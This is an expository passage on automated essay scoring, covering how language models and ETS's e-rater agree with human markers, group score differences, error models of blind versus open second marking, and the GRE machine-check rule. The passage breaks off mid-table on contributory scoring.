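*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* compared human marks with those given by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on a scale of 0 to 100, to psychology assignments from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham universities. The researchers used a fifth of the 761 assignments to choose the best instructions for each model and tested the models on the other 608. The best single model reached a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of .61 at Cambridge, .41 at Nottingham and .33 at Manchester Metropolitan. At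 Manchester Metropolitan, no model put more than 37% of the assignments in the same degree class as the human marker.

All three models bunched their marks. When the human marks for two assignments differed by 10 points, the models' marks differed by only about 2.5 to 3. Averaged across the three models, assignments with human marks below 50 got 11.6 points too many, and those with first-class marks (70 or more) got 11.9 too few. In the middle of the scale, between 60 and 64, the average error was only 3.8 points. Telling the models to avoid bunching did not make any of them more accurate.

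Stretching the marks afterwards improved the agreement statistic without making the marks more accurate. Claude's QWK rose from .39 to .49 across the three universities, but its average error rose slightly, from 7.4 points to 7.6. Stretching moved the marks towards the ends of the scale, which also magnified each mistake.

Using several models did little to help. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. They also agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the human markers. A second model therefore can't replace a person as a check on the first.

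The study can't show how well two human markers would agree on the same assignments, because each assignment had a single mark agreed by the university. It relies on earlier studies for that comparison. In one study of a UK psychology degree, correlations between first and second markers ranged from .47 to .93 on compulsory courses. The models' agreement with human marks looks reasonable compared with the bottom of that range but poor compared with the top.

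In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had several people mark the same essays. Five experienced markers at Durham University scored 60 scripts, some written by AI, each containing five essays of about 300 words on topics such as interpretations of quantum mechanics. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two markers put the work in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The average rank correlation between two human markers was .05, so knowing how one marker ranked the scripts was almost no help in predicting how another would.

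This is probably partly because the scripts were hard to tell apart in quality. Human marks averaged 66, with a standard deviation of only 6, and were given in steps of five. Two markers typically differed by about 7 points, more than the standard deviation.

Five language models did no better at ranking the essays. Without a marking scheme, they also gave much lower marks than people did, averaging 52. The researchers then showed the models five sample scripts, from weak to strong, with their marks. This cut the gap between the average of the five models' marks and the human average from about 13 points to about 3. But the rank correlation between the two averages was only .03, and it had been close to zero without the sample scripts too. Like the constant engine in the example above, the models now gave roughly the marks people give but did not rank the essays as people did.

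The results also don't show that the models beat the human markers. The 3-point difference is between the average of five models and the average of five people, while the 7-point difference is between two individual human markers. The Hewlett competition had a similar mismatch.

The same models did far better on other physics work. The table gives rank correlations for individual models that had no model answers or sample scripts:

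| Task | Agreement between people | Rank correlation, model and people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology assignments, Cambridge | Not measured | .58 to .67 |
| Psychology assignments, Nottingham | Not measured | .43 to .46 |
| Psychology assignments, Manchester Metropolitan | Not measured | .34 to .43 |
| Short physics essays | Rank correlation of .05 | −.01 to .15 |
| University physics exam questions | One marker each | .61 to .69 |
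| School and textbook physics questions | Three markers unanimous on 77% | .72 to .85 |
| Scientific plots | Average difference of 2.4 to 5.2 marks out of 70 | .84 to .91 |

Agreement is higher on tasks with checkable answers. But the answers to the physics questions came from older AI models, and Yeadon and colleagues treat those results as an upper limit on what to expect with real students. The essay result is also a reason to measure human agreement first. When people disagree about which essays are better, a low correlation with their average mark isn't enough to tell whether the engine scored the essays badly.

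### Differences between groups

Machine and human scores can agree well overall but still differ for particular groups. ETS found notable differences between average e-rater and human scores for certain demographic groups on an earlier version of the GRE. A 2012 TOEFL study cited in FutureEd's *New Evidence Affirms Teachers Should Go Slow Using AI to Grade Essays* found that e-rater tended to give candidates from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher scores than human raters did. One possible reason is that some candidates had memorised well-structured paragraphs, which human raters could easily see were off-topic.

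In their 2018 report (GRE-18-01), Ramineni and Williamson looked for the causes of disagreement between human and e-rater scores on GRE essays. They used statistical models to find out which kinds of essay the human and machine scores differed on, and had people review essays. They also studied shell text, stock wording that a candidate can prepare in advance and use with almost any topic. They considered whether the problem lay with e-rater, the human scores, or both.

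Ramineni and Williamson found that raters seemed to apply conditional rules, while e-rater added up weighted features. This suggests how a group difference could arise even if nationality played no part in the scoring. Raters may cap the scores of essays that are well organised but full of grammar errors, and e-rater won't, so a group that writes more of these essays will get higher scores from e-rater than from raters. ETS used e-rater only as a check, with discrepancy thresholds, and they report that this kept the differences from harming candidates' reported scores.

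With GPT-4o the difference went the other way. Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS gave the model 13,121 argumentative essays that American students in grades 8 to 12 had written between 2015 and 2019. GPT-4o scored them from 1 to 6 using the same rubric as the human raters, without any sample essays. Neither the raters nor the model had information about the students' race. FutureEd, in a column by the journalist Jill Barshay, reports these averages:

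| Students | Human raters | GPT-4o | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Asian American | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| White, Black and Hispanic | – | – | about 0.9 each |

GPT-4o would have failed the usual criteria even without a comparison by race. The largest standard deviation possible on a scale from 1 to 6 is 2.5, so the 0.9-point gap between its scores and human scores is at least .36 standard deviations, more than twice the limit of .15. Asian American students received an extra penalty of roughly a quarter of a point, which Johnson and Zhang considered large enough to matter.

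The bunching of GPT-4o's scores might explain at least part of the gap for Asian American students. The raters gave 732 essays a 6, and GPT-4o gave only three. Asian American students had the highest average from the raters, so a model that rarely gives top scores could lower their scores the most. They scored 0.6 points above the overall average with the raters and 0.4 points above it with GPT-4o. The same drop would occur if GPT-4o shrank every difference between essays by a third, regardless of the students' race.

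If GPT-4o shrank all score differences equally, groups with lower human averages should have lost fewer points than groups with higher ones. But White, Black and Hispanic students all lost about 0.9 points, so shrinking can't be the full explanation unless their human averages were close together. A better test would compare Asian American students with others whose essays got the same human score, though even that would be imperfect because a single human score contains chance error.

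FutureEd describes a 2021 engine, built on the language model BERT, that gave Asian American students higher scores than human raters did on reading comprehension answers. The direction of the difference therefore varies between engines, and a program can't assume that evidence about one engine will hold for the next. The groups also differ, since TOEFL candidates from East Asia are writing in a foreign language, while many Asian American students grew up speaking English.

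Researchers do not appear to have repeated the GPT-4o test on the same essays with a newer model. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* cites two related studies, published in 2024 and 2025, which found that language models can infer a writer's gender, race or first language from the text, and that the models' scoring biases were largest when the inference was correct. Removing names from essays would not prevent models from making these inferences.

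### Agreement and the ability to write

Agreement is evidence that an engine can reproduce particular raters' judgments on particular prompts, but it is not direct evidence that the engine or the raters are measuring writing ability. One of the Hewlett prompts asked students to describe the obstacles to docking airships at the Empire State Building, and the scoring notes listed the acceptable answers, such as flammable gases and violent air currents. Perelman, who had taken one programming class in 1967, was fairly confident he could write a program to score these responses by counting key words and phrases. Such a program might agree closely with the raters, but it would be measuring whether students had found the right facts in a passage.

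Two scorers can also reach similar marks for different reasons. In the study of undergraduate marking, the researchers measured 33 features of each assignment, such as vocabulary, sentence complexity and length. These features, together with the student's university, explained 38.5% of the variation in the models' average marks but only 11.1% in the human marks. Part of the gap arises because averaging three models removes some chance variation, but each model also showed a gap separately. Complex sentences were associated with higher marks from the models but had no detectable effect on the human marks.

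Human scores are not a perfect standard. The true score in PRMSE is the average score from many raters, so it evens out one rater's occasional errors but not a bias that all the raters share, such as rewarding length. Agreement can also rise for reasons unrelated to quality if the human rater has already seen the engine's score.

Williamson and colleagues included independent measures among their five kinds of evidence because results from outside the scoring session are harder to dismiss. Monaghan and Bridgeman's early GRE comparison tested scores against ratings of the candidate's writing on another day, so an engine couldn't do well merely by matching one rater's chance errors. But those ratings were also made by humans. Grades in later writing courses would come from different people reading different work, though they also depend on attendance, effort and each teacher's standards.

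## Why does it matter that the two scores are made independently?

A rater who has seen the engine's score may shift their own score towards it, which makes a match between the two weaker evidence about the essay. A testing program can use a simple model of scoring error to work out what it loses as a result when it averages the two scores and when it uses the gap between them to catch mistakes.

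### A score as a true score plus an error

The model comes from classical test theory, a standard statistical account of test scores. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, writes it as:

$$X = T + \varepsilon$$

A rater's score $X$ is the essay's true score $T$ plus the rater's error $\varepsilon$. Uto makes the standard assumptions that these errors average zero, that they don't depend on how good the essay is, and that one rater's error on an essay doesn't help predict another's. Showing one rater the other's score breaks the last assumption.

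Suppose a rater's errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and so do the engine's. If the errors correlate at $\rho$, the standard deviation of the error in the average of the two scores is:

$$0.6 \times \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

| Correlation between the two errors | Standard deviation of the error in the average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 |
| .25 | 0.47 |
| .5 | 0.52 |
| .75 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.60 |

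A second score reduces the typical error by about 30% if the two scores' errors are independent, but by only about 13% if the errors correlate at .5. If every pair of scorers has errors that correlate at .5, the error in their average never falls below 0.42, however many scorers there are, whereas two independent scorers would be enough to reach that figure.

*Review of Double Marking Research* (2014), by England's exams regulator Ofqual, describes a 1964 experiment in which four biology teachers marked essay answers from 290 scripts. Any two teachers' marks correlated at .64 on average. When the researcher averaged the marks of each pair of teachers, the averages correlated at .84. The model predicts only .78 for two pairs with no teacher in common. Pairs that include the same teacher also share that teacher's errors, which raises the correlation and could explain the difference.

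Newer studies have found smaller gains. In one study of 512,224 marks from live English exams in six subjects, double marking improved reliability only slightly across a range of question types. Averaging can't remove much error from a question that examiners already mark consistently, but essays usually leave more room for improvement.

In 1967 Cox objected to combining several examiners' marks, arguing that it is only a way of getting the same mark every time and doesn't mean that the examiners agree about an essay's value. Pilliner replied in 1969 that this was a problem only if the examiners were each highly consistent and strongly disagreed with one another. Diederich's readers, some of whom valued ideas and others mechanics, came closer to that than a trained team would. An engine is as consistent as a scorer can be, so Cox's objection has some force for any kind of essay that the engine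 scores very differently from people.

### What a gap between two scores reveals

*The Computer as a Silent Partner*, a study that used simulated essays and scores, argues that when a rater's score and an engine's score differ widely, the rater's score is probably fairly far from the true score. If the rater and the engine are equally error-prone, the best guess from the gap alone is that half of it is the rater's error. For example, a 2 from the rater and a 4 from the engine suggest that the 2 is about a point too low.

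The same gap is much less informative about the average of the two scores. The 2 may be too low or the 4 too high, and if both scorers are equally error-prone, the gap doesn't show whether their average, 3, is too high or too low. Some testing programs that use two human raters respond to a large gap by getting a third score and averaging it with whichever of the first two is closer. *The Computer as a Silent Partner* reports that this increases the error in the final score. Gaps are therefore most useful where only one of the two scores counts.

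They also become rarer when the scorers' errors overlap. With a standard deviation of 0.6 for each score, and errors that follow a bell curve, independent scores differ by more than a point on about 24% of essays. If the errors correlate at .5, the figure is about 10%. The rater is equally inaccurate in both cases, and is more than a point from the true score on about 10% of essays. But the program sends less than half as many essays to another person. (These figures ignore the rounding of scores to whole points.)

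### When the rater sees the machine's score

Suppose a rater would have given an essay the score $H$, but first sees the machine's score $M$ and moves a share $w$ of the way towards it. The rater's new score and the remaining gap are:

$$H' = H + w(M-H) \qquad\qquad M - H' = (1-w)(M-H)$$

With $w = 0.5$, a rater who sees the machine's score moves halfway towards it, so the gap between the two scores halves. If the rule is to send an essay to another person when the scores differ by more than one point, this can prevent another reading. For example, a rater who would have given a 2 sees the machine's 4 and gives a 3. The scores now differ by exactly one point, so nobody else reads the essay.

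The machine also gains influence over the result. If the program averages the two scores, the candidate gets:

$$\frac{H'+M}{2} = \frac{1-w}{2}\,H + \frac{1+w}{2}\,M$$

With $w = 0.5$, the rater's own judgment gets 25% of the weight and the machine's score 75%, although the program's rules weight them equally. The candidate in the example gets 3.5 instead of 3. The table shows how this changes with $w$, using the same one-point rule.

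| Share of the way the rater moves | Original gap needed to bring in another person | Machine's weight in the rater's score | Machine's weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | More than 1 point | 0% | 50% |
| 0.25 | More than 1.33 points | 25% | 62.5% |
| 0.5 | More than 2 points | 50% | 75% |
| 0.75 | More than 4 points | 75% | 87.5% |

The third column matters most for check scores. Officially the machine's score never enters the result, but if the rater has moved halfway towards it, half of the score that the program reports as human comes from the machine.

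Meanwhile, the agreement statistics improve when raters can see the engine's scores. Suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, and the rater and the engine each make independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.6. Their scores correlate at .64, below the usual minimum of .70. If the rater moves each score halfway toward the engine's, the correlation rises to .91. An engine that always gave the true score would correlate at only .80 (the square root of .64) with a rater who hadn't seen its scores. An ordinary engine would therefore look better than a perfect one if raters saw only the ordinary engine's scores.

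The error in the average of the two scores now has a standard deviation of 0.47, up from 0.42 when the rater scored blind. The rater's new score also gives the program no new information, because it is only a mixture of $H$ and $M$. A program that has both original scores can mix them in any proportion, but one that has only the mixture can't recover the rater's own judgment without knowing $w$, which probably varies from rater to rater and from essay to essay.

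Seeing another score also distorts the statistics that programs use to monitor human scoring. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues explain in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* (2020) that researchers can estimate the error in human scores if two independently and randomly chosen raters score some of the essays. If the second rater has seen the first score, the estimate comes out too low. Similarly, McCaffrey and colleagues note that scoring leaders who re-score a rater's essays may need to do so without knowing the original scores if the program's reliability statistics assume independence.

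### Blind and open second marking

English exam boards have long had senior examiners check other examiners' marks, and the senior examiners could sometimes see the original marks. Research on this practice fits the model. In a 1979 study, the average difference between the first and second marks was about half as large when the second examiner could see the first examiner's marks and comments, which is what $w = 0.5$ would produce. *An investigation of targeted double marking for GCSE and GCE*, by the exam board AQA, compared double marking on clean scripts and on scripts that carried the first examiner's marks. The clean scripts gave a small increase in reliability.

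But a blind mark isn't necessarily closer to the truth than an open one. Ofqual's *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015) compared ways of handling candidates' requests to have their exams checked. Thirty-two senior examiners worked on 280 scripts from three exams. In one arrangement, an examiner reviewed the script with the original marks visible. In another, a single examiner marked a clean copy. In a third, two examiners marked clean copies separately, then discussed any differences until they agreed on a mark. The researchers estimated each script's true score by averaging all the marks that single examiners had given to clean copies of it.

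The two examiners working separately came closest to the estimated true score, matching it exactly on 28% of scripts and coming within two marks on 86%, compared with 18% and 74% for the original marks. The open review came second, typically five or six percentage points behind, ahead of the single blind re-mark. Ofqual suggested that a fresh examiner may introduce new mistakes, such as misreading part of an answer.

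The average used for comparison should have favoured the single blind re-mark, because it included those marks. This makes the open review's advantage more convincing. The average may also have made the pairs look better than they were, because their discussions began from the same blind marks.

Under the model, a review could be more accurate than a single blind re-mark. A reviewer who moves halfway towards the original mark produces something like the average of two marks, with an error of 0.42 in the earlier example, while a blind re-mark that replaces the original has an error of 0.6. For the same reason, a rater who has seen a good engine's score may give a more accurate score than one who hasn't. Blind scoring helps when the program keeps both scores, because the program can average them to get the same improvement and can also check the gap between them.

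The pairs of markers in the Ofqual study saw each other's marks only after both had finished. Independence has to last only until the program has recorded both scores.

### What hiding the score doesn't fix

An engine and a rater can make the same errors without seeing each other's scores, because developers train the engine on human scores. Suppose each scorer's error has a part shared with the other scorer and a separate part, each with a standard deviation of 0.42. Each scorer's total error then has a standard deviation of 0.6, and the two scorers' errors correlate at .5. Averaging the two scores reduces the separate part from 0.42 to 0.3 but leaves the shared part at 0.42, so the error in the average is 0.52.

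Wind, Wolfe and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Rater Effects in Training Sets*, used data from a large writing assessment to study how rater effects, such as severity or bunching scores around the middle, influence a scoring engine. They concluded that the engine may reproduce these effects if they are present in its training scores. Loukina and colleagues review research in which random errors in the training data did much less harm than systematic ones. A testing program can therefore limit the problem by having many raters score the training essays, so that the engine doesn't learn one person's habits, but this doesn't help with habits that most of the raters share.

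Those habits aren't error in the model either, because $T$ is an average over the same raters. If researchers estimate the correlation between errors from the pool's own scores, they will therefore understate how much the engine and the rater have in common.

In the early GRE comparison, one human plus e-rater slightly outdid two humans, which is some evidence that the engine's errors needn't overlap much with a human rater's. Monaghan and Bridgeman also report that on the argument prompts e-rater's correlation with a human rater was .76, compared with .81 between two humans. An engine that agrees less closely with raters could still add more than a second person if its errors were mostly separate from the rater's, or if it made fewer random errors.

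Raters may also be able to guess the machine's score. If they know that an engine tends to reward length, for example, they can predict a high score for a long, weak essay and raise their own. They would have a reason to do this if the testing program judged them by how often they agreed with the engine. The formula for the shrinking gap still applies, with the rater's guess in place of the machine's score, so hiding that score is less effective when raters can guess it accurately.

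Finally, a blind second score from a person is expensive. In 2014, Ofqual estimated that double marking every exam would effectively double what exam boards spend on examiners, when the boards were already struggling to recruit enough examiners. Students in England had produced around 16 million scripts in the summer of 2012. Ofqual thought that better questions and mark schemes would improve reliability at a fraction of the cost.

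With an engine, a program can get a second, independent score without a second examiner. The main cost is then paying for another human reading when the two scores differ widely, though raters also lose any time they might have saved by starting from the engine's score. If the program shows raters the engine's score, it will pay for fewer extra readings, but it will no longer send on some essays that a rater working alone would have scored very differently from the engine.

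## How does a machine check a human rater on the GRE?

ETS began using e-rater as a blind check on GRE essays in 2008. A human rater and e-rater scored each essay separately, and ETS then compared the two scores, so the machine score could not influence the rater. *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) collects ETS's summaries of the research behind this method. ETS still used the method when Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman argued for combining the human and machine scores instead, in *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section* (2017).

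Candidates in those years wrote an issue essay and an argument essay, as on the GMAT.

### The rule

The rater gave the essay a whole number from 0 to 6. E-rater's score could be any number on that scale, including fractions such as 3.7. If the two scores were within half a point of each other, the rater's score became the essay's score. Otherwise, a second rater read the essay and ETS averaged only the two human scores. If those were more than a point apart, ETS obtained another human score. ETS's technical report on the change, *Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2012), gives the same half-point threshold.

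Here are three invented essays:

| Essay | First rater | E-rater | Gap | Second rater | Essay score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4.3 | 0.3 | Not needed | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 3 | 2.5 |
| C | 3 | 4.4 | 1.4 | 3 | 3 |

On essay B, the first rater was probably too harsh, perhaps from tiredness. The second reading raises the score by half a point. If the essay deserved a 3, half of the first rater's error remains, because ETS averages the two scores instead of replacing the doubtful one. On essay C, the engine was wrong, perhaps because the essay was long and padded. ETS has to get an extra reading as a result, but the candidate isn't harmed.

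If the second rater had given essay B a 4, the two raters would have been two points apart and a third rater would have read it. When ETS used only human raters, it averaged the two closest scores in such cases.

The reported score was the average of the two essay scores, rounded up to the nearest half point. A candidate with essay A for one task and essay B for the other would average 3.25 and receive 3.5. Without the second reading of essay B, the candidate would have received 3. Each rater worked on only one of the two tasks, so at least two people contributed to every reported score, even when both essays passed the check.

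Some ETS researchers say instead that a second person reads the essay unless the rater's score exactly matches e-rater's rounded score. Raters give only whole numbers, so the two versions of the rule differ only when e-rater's score falls exactly halfway between two whole numbers. For example, any e-rater score within half a point of 4 rounds to 4.

ETS allowed less disagreement between a rater and its scoring engine, e-rater, than between two raters. If two raters gave an essay a 3 and a 4, ETS averaged their scores without another reading, but it required another reading if a rater gave the essay a 3 and e-rater gave it a 4.

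### From proposal to practice

Brent Bridgeman of ETS proposed the check in December 2004. Critics had argued that clever nonsense could fool an engine, that an engine might mark down brilliant but unconventional writing, and that one trained on native speakers' essays might not suit other candidates. Bridgeman's answer was to report only human scores. When the engine's score disagreed with the rater's, a second reader could find out whether the first rater had been tired or something in the essay had misled the engine.

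In his test on people who had taken the GRE twice, the check achieved about 70% of the improvement a full second reading would have brought, measured by how often scores fell within half a point of the other sitting. Monaghan and Bridgeman also report that scores fell within one point 92.5% of the time with a single rater, 93.9% with a checked rater and 94.0% with two raters. By that measure, the check achieved nearly all of the improvement with second readings on only about 15% of essays, so a second reading helps more when the program reserves it for doubtful essays.

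ETS then ran a much larger evaluation, using more than 750,000 essays from September 2006 to September 2007. The essays covered 113 issue prompts and 139 argument prompts, and each essay had two human scores. Ramineni and colleagues originally wanted to know whether e-rater could replace one of the two raters outright. They compared models that had separate weights for each prompt, one set of weights for all prompts, or shared weights with a starting value adjusted to each prompt's average human score.

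All three kinds of model met the usual agreement limits overall, but the fully shared model did badly on some argument prompts. On 13 of them its agreement with raters was below the .70 minimum, and on 37 its average score differed from the human average by more than .15 standard deviations. The researchers recommended the adjusted version for issue essays and separate models for argument essays.

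ETS also had to decide which essays e-rater should not score. E-rater's warning flags caught 96% of the issue essays and 93% of the argument essays that raters had given a 0, and they required a second human reading for only about 1% of issue essays and 3% of argument essays. E-rater had rejected essays of more than 800 words, but most of those had between 800 and 1,000. Raters had given the top score to 35% of the issue essays and 74% of the argument essays in that range, so ETS raised the limit to 1,000 words.

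ETS dropped its plan to replace a human rater with e-rater because the gap between e-rater's scores and human scores varied between groups of candidates. On issue essays, e-rater's average score for candidates in China was as much as 0.60 standard deviations higher than the human raters' average. ETS instead used e-rater's score only to check the human rater's, and did not count it in the result.

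ETS expected 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays to need a second human rater, more than Bridgeman's test had suggested. Monaghan and Bridgeman don't state the threshold behind the earlier 15%, but it was presumably wider. Even so, a candidate's two essays would need about 2.9 human readings instead of four. More than 655,000 people took the GRE in 2012, according to Zhang's *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* (2013). At that volume, the check would save over 700,000 human readings a year, not counting third readings.

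The cheaper, machine-checked scores correlated with other measures about as strongly as the all-human scores did. In ETS's simulation, both correlated at .62 with GRE verbal scores. The correlation with undergraduate grades was .22 for the machine-checked scores and .20 for the all-human scores, a difference too small to matter in practice.

PowerScore's *3 Key Facts about e-Rater and Automated GRE Essay Scores* (2016) says a 2014 ETS report found that the writing score was the same about 98% of the time whether ETS used the machine check or all-human scoring. Taken literally, this seems too high. With the check, more than half of the essays would keep a single rater's score, and a second rater would often have given a neighbouring score, which can be enough to move the reported score by half a point. The figure may count scores half a point apart as the same.

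### Where to set the threshold

A narrower threshold finds more bad scores but requires more readings. The earlier error model gives a rough estimate of this trade-off. If the rater's and the engine's errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the rater is more than a point from the true score on about 96 of every 1,000 essays.

| Threshold | Essays needing a second rater, per 1,000 | Large rater errors missed, out of 96 |
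|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 77 | 63 |
| 1 point | 239 | 34 |
| 0.5 points | 556 | 11 |

Narrowing the threshold from 1.5 points to 1 requires between five and six extra readings for each additional large error found. Narrowing it again to half a point requires about 14 for each. Most essays sent to a second rater at the half-point threshold don't contain a large rater error, but the extra readings still make their scores more reliable.

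The model ignores rounding, and nobody knows the exact error of GRE raters. But ETS's forecast of 41% to 47% is much closer to the half-point row than to the others, as expected.

ETS chose half a point for a different reason. According to Ramineni and colleagues, this threshold ensured that no group of candidates had a score difference that exceeded the limits. The order of their account suggests that ETS settled on half a point while it was still considering including e-rater's score in the result, and kept the same threshold after deciding to use e-rater as a check. With a half-point limit, averaging in e-rater's score could have moved an essay's score by no more than a quarter of a point.

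ETS researchers recommended wider limits for the TOEFL, where e-rater's score did count. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the TOEFL Independent and Integrated* (2012) gives a limit of 1.5 points for the independent task, in which candidates argued for their own opinion, and 1 point for the integrated task, which drew on a reading passage and a lecture.

### Keeping group differences out of the result

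The gap for candidates in China persisted after 2008. Ramineni, Williamson and Weng examined GRE essays from July 2009 to February 2010, including 4,005 issue essays written in China. Human raters gave these an average of 2.96, and e-rater gave them 3.41. For India, Japan, Korea and Taiwan, the differences on issue essays were all below 0.1 standard deviations.

If ETS had averaged each rater's score with e-rater's, Chinese test takers' average would have risen to about 3.19, while most other groups' averages would have stayed the same. With e-rater used as a check instead, its higher scores mostly led to extra readings. An essay that a rater scored at 3 and e-rater at 4 went to a second rater, who on average would be no more generous than the first.

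A little of the bias can still get through, because the engine influences which human scores stand. Suppose an essay deserves a 3, and each of two raters would give it a 2 with 20% probability, a 3 with 60% and a 4 with 20%.

| E-rater's score | Average result when the rater gives 2 | When the rater gives 3 | When the rater gives 4 | Overall average | Second readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (accurate) | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 40% |
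| 4 (a point too high) | 2.5 | 3 | 4 | 3.1 | 80% |

If e-rater is accurate, a second rater corrects harsh and generous scores equally. If e-rater scores a point too high, harsh scores still get a second reading, but generous ones stand because they match e-rater's. Final scores are then a tenth of a point too high on average. They would be half a point too high if the rater's score were simply averaged with e-rater's, without ever calling a second rater.

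The effect reverses for a group whose essays the engine scores too low. On argument essays, e-rater's average for African American candidates was up to 0.18 standard deviations below the raters'. For these candidates, the rule would tend to accept harsh human scores and send generous ones to a second rater. ETS's simulation found no group differences of concern in the checked scores, and Ramineni and Williamson concluded that the thresholds had protected candidates' results. ETS researchers were judging ETS's own procedure, but the arithmetic also suggests that the remaining bias was small.

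Candidates from the groups that e-rater misjudged most would have received more human readings. ETS would have paid for these extra readings, which should have made the candidates' scores slightly more reliable.

### A deliberately biased engine

In August 2011 ETS introduced a revised GRE in which the same argument could come with different writing instructions, which ETS calls variants. One variant, for example, asks candidates to examine the argument's unstated assumptions, and another asks what questions they would need answered before accepting a recommendation. The variants were meant to make memorised essays less useful, but ETS also had to find out whether e-rater could score the responses adequately.

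An early trial of e-rater was encouraging. In late 2009, volunteers who had just finished the real test wrote 17,356 usable essays on twelve variants. On argument essays, e-rater's scores correlated with a human rater's at .74, the same as two human raters' scores with each other. On issue essays, the correlation was .82 between e-rater and a human rater, and .77 between two human raters. The average human and machine scores differed by more than .07 standard deviations on only one variant, where e-rater's average was .17 lower. But the essays didn't count towards anyone's result, so some volunteers may not have tried very hard.

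Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, then tested the check on the revised GRE in four phases. They first found that people scored the new prompts consistently enough to provide a standard for the engine. Next they built eight versions of e-rater for each type of essay. A version could have a separate model for each prompt, each variant or each group of similar variants, or one generic model for everything. They built each of these four kinds with and without features that measure an essay's content.

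The generic model, which needs no new scored essays for each added prompt, was a good alternative to the more specialised models. In the third phase, the researchers tested the models on people who took the test between 18 March and 18 June 2012, after ETS had introduced scoring benchmarks for its raters. The generic model still performed well on individual essay scores and the overall writing score.

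In the last phase, the researchers deliberately biased e-rater's scores to simulate training it on a weaker group of candidates than usual. Developers train an engine on essays from whoever takes the test while they are collecting data, and the candidates of spring 2012 may have been such a group. The need for adjudication rose by 5% to 8%. If these are percentage points, ETS would have had to pay for 50 to 80 more readings per 1,000 essays. If they are a proportion of the second readings ETS already expected, the increase would be only about 20 to 40.

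The bias also brought the final writing scores closer to those from all-human scoring, in which two raters read every essay. Under the check, a second rater reads an essay only when the first rater and the engine disagree. A worse engine disagrees with the first rater more often, so more essays get a second rater and the procedure becomes more like all-human scoring. If the engine disagreed with the first rater on every essay, the two procedures would be identical and the check would save no money.

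A biased engine therefore mainly adds expense under this rule, whereas in a contributory arrangement it changes candidates' scores directly. But the rule also makes close agreement between checked scores and all-human scores poor evidence that the engine is good.

### What the check cannot catch

The rule depends on the rater and the engine making different mistakes. The threshold table assumes their errors are independent, and there a half-point limit misses 11 of the 96 large rater errors per 1,000 essays. If the errors correlate at .5, the same limit misses about 37, and second readings fall from 556 to about 405 per 1,000. A program that judged engines by how few second readings they caused would therefore prefer the engine that let through more than three times as many large errors.

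ETS's forecast of 41% for issue essays is almost the same as the figure for overlapping errors, but e-rater and GRE raters may not share that many mistakes. Two accurate scorers with independent errors would also disagree less often than the model's 556. The rate of second readings therefore doesn't show whether e-rater is accurate or makes the same mistakes as the rater.

Human raters and scoring engines probably make some of the same errors, since engines learn from human scores. Zhang notes that long, memorised passages and sophisticated words may influence people as well as software, and that engines of that period could not directly assess argumentation, critical thinking or the truth of a claim. Suppose a hurried rater gives a 5 to a fluent essay with a weak argument. E-rater, which measures the fluency, will probably also score it near 5, and nobody will read the essay again. The check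 is better at catching a rater who scores a well-written essay too harshly than one who misses a bad argument in it. This weakness affects a large part of what the GRE set out to measure, which is analytical writing.

The rule also made it harder for ETS to study its own raters. Once the check was in use, only essays with a discrepancy received two human scores. When Ramineni, Williamson and Weng investigated the group differences, they therefore had to build and evaluate new versions of e-rater against a single human score per essay. The essays with two human scores were not a suitable substitute, because a rater and the engine had disagreed on them, and raters may well find such essays harder to score than most.

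A testing program can look for errors that the check misses by also sending a random sample of the essays that pass it to a second rater. The sample would show how often a rater and an engine agree on a score that another person would dispute, but it would not reveal a scoring habit that most raters share.

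## What changes when the machine's score counts towards the result?

Under the check that ETS introduced on the GRE in 2008, e-rater's score could trigger the use of another rater but could not itself add or remove a point. With a contributory score, the testing program combines the engine's score with the rater's, so any feature of an essay that raises the engine's score can also raise the candidate's result. The GMAT worked this way for years, with an engine replacing one of two raters and the program averaging the ratings. The GMAT has since dropped its essay, which leaves the GRE and the TOEFL as the main ETS tests where the choice between these two methods still matters.

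### ETS's 2017 proposal for the GRE

Breyer and colleagues wanted to replace the GRE's check score with a contributory score. They compared six ways of computing the result on six samples of essays, some from live tests and some from validity studies, which collect extra evidence on whether scores mean what they should. Their approach combined human and machine scores both for each essay and for the whole writing section, which then had two essays.

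Combining scores can change the result even when the rater and the engine nearly agree. Suppose a rater gives the issue essay a 4 and e-rater gives it 3.8, while the argument essay has already gone to a second rater and ended on 2.5. If e-rater's score is only a check, the issue essay keeps its 4 and the section average is 3.25, which ETS rounds up to 3.5. If e-rater's score counts equally with the rater's, the issue essay gets 3.9 and the section average is 3.2, which rounds to 3, half a point lower.

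The main argument for contributory scoring is reliability. When a rater gives a 4 and e-rater gives 3.8, a check confirms the 4 and discards the rest of the information in e-rater's score. A contributory score keeps it. If the engine's score $M$ has weight $w$ and the rater's score $H$ has the remaining weight, the result $S$ and the standard deviation of its error are:

$$S = (1-w)H + wM \qquad\qquad \sigma_S = \sqrt{(1-w)^2\sigma_H^2 + w^2\sigma_M^2}$$

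Here $\sigma_H$ and $\sigma_M$ are the standard deviations of the rater's and the engine's errors, and the formula assumes the errors are independent. The table shows results for two engines, with $\sigma_H$ set at 0.6 points as in the earlier examples.

| Engine's weight | Error if the engine's own error is 0.6 | Error if the engine's own error is 0.8 |
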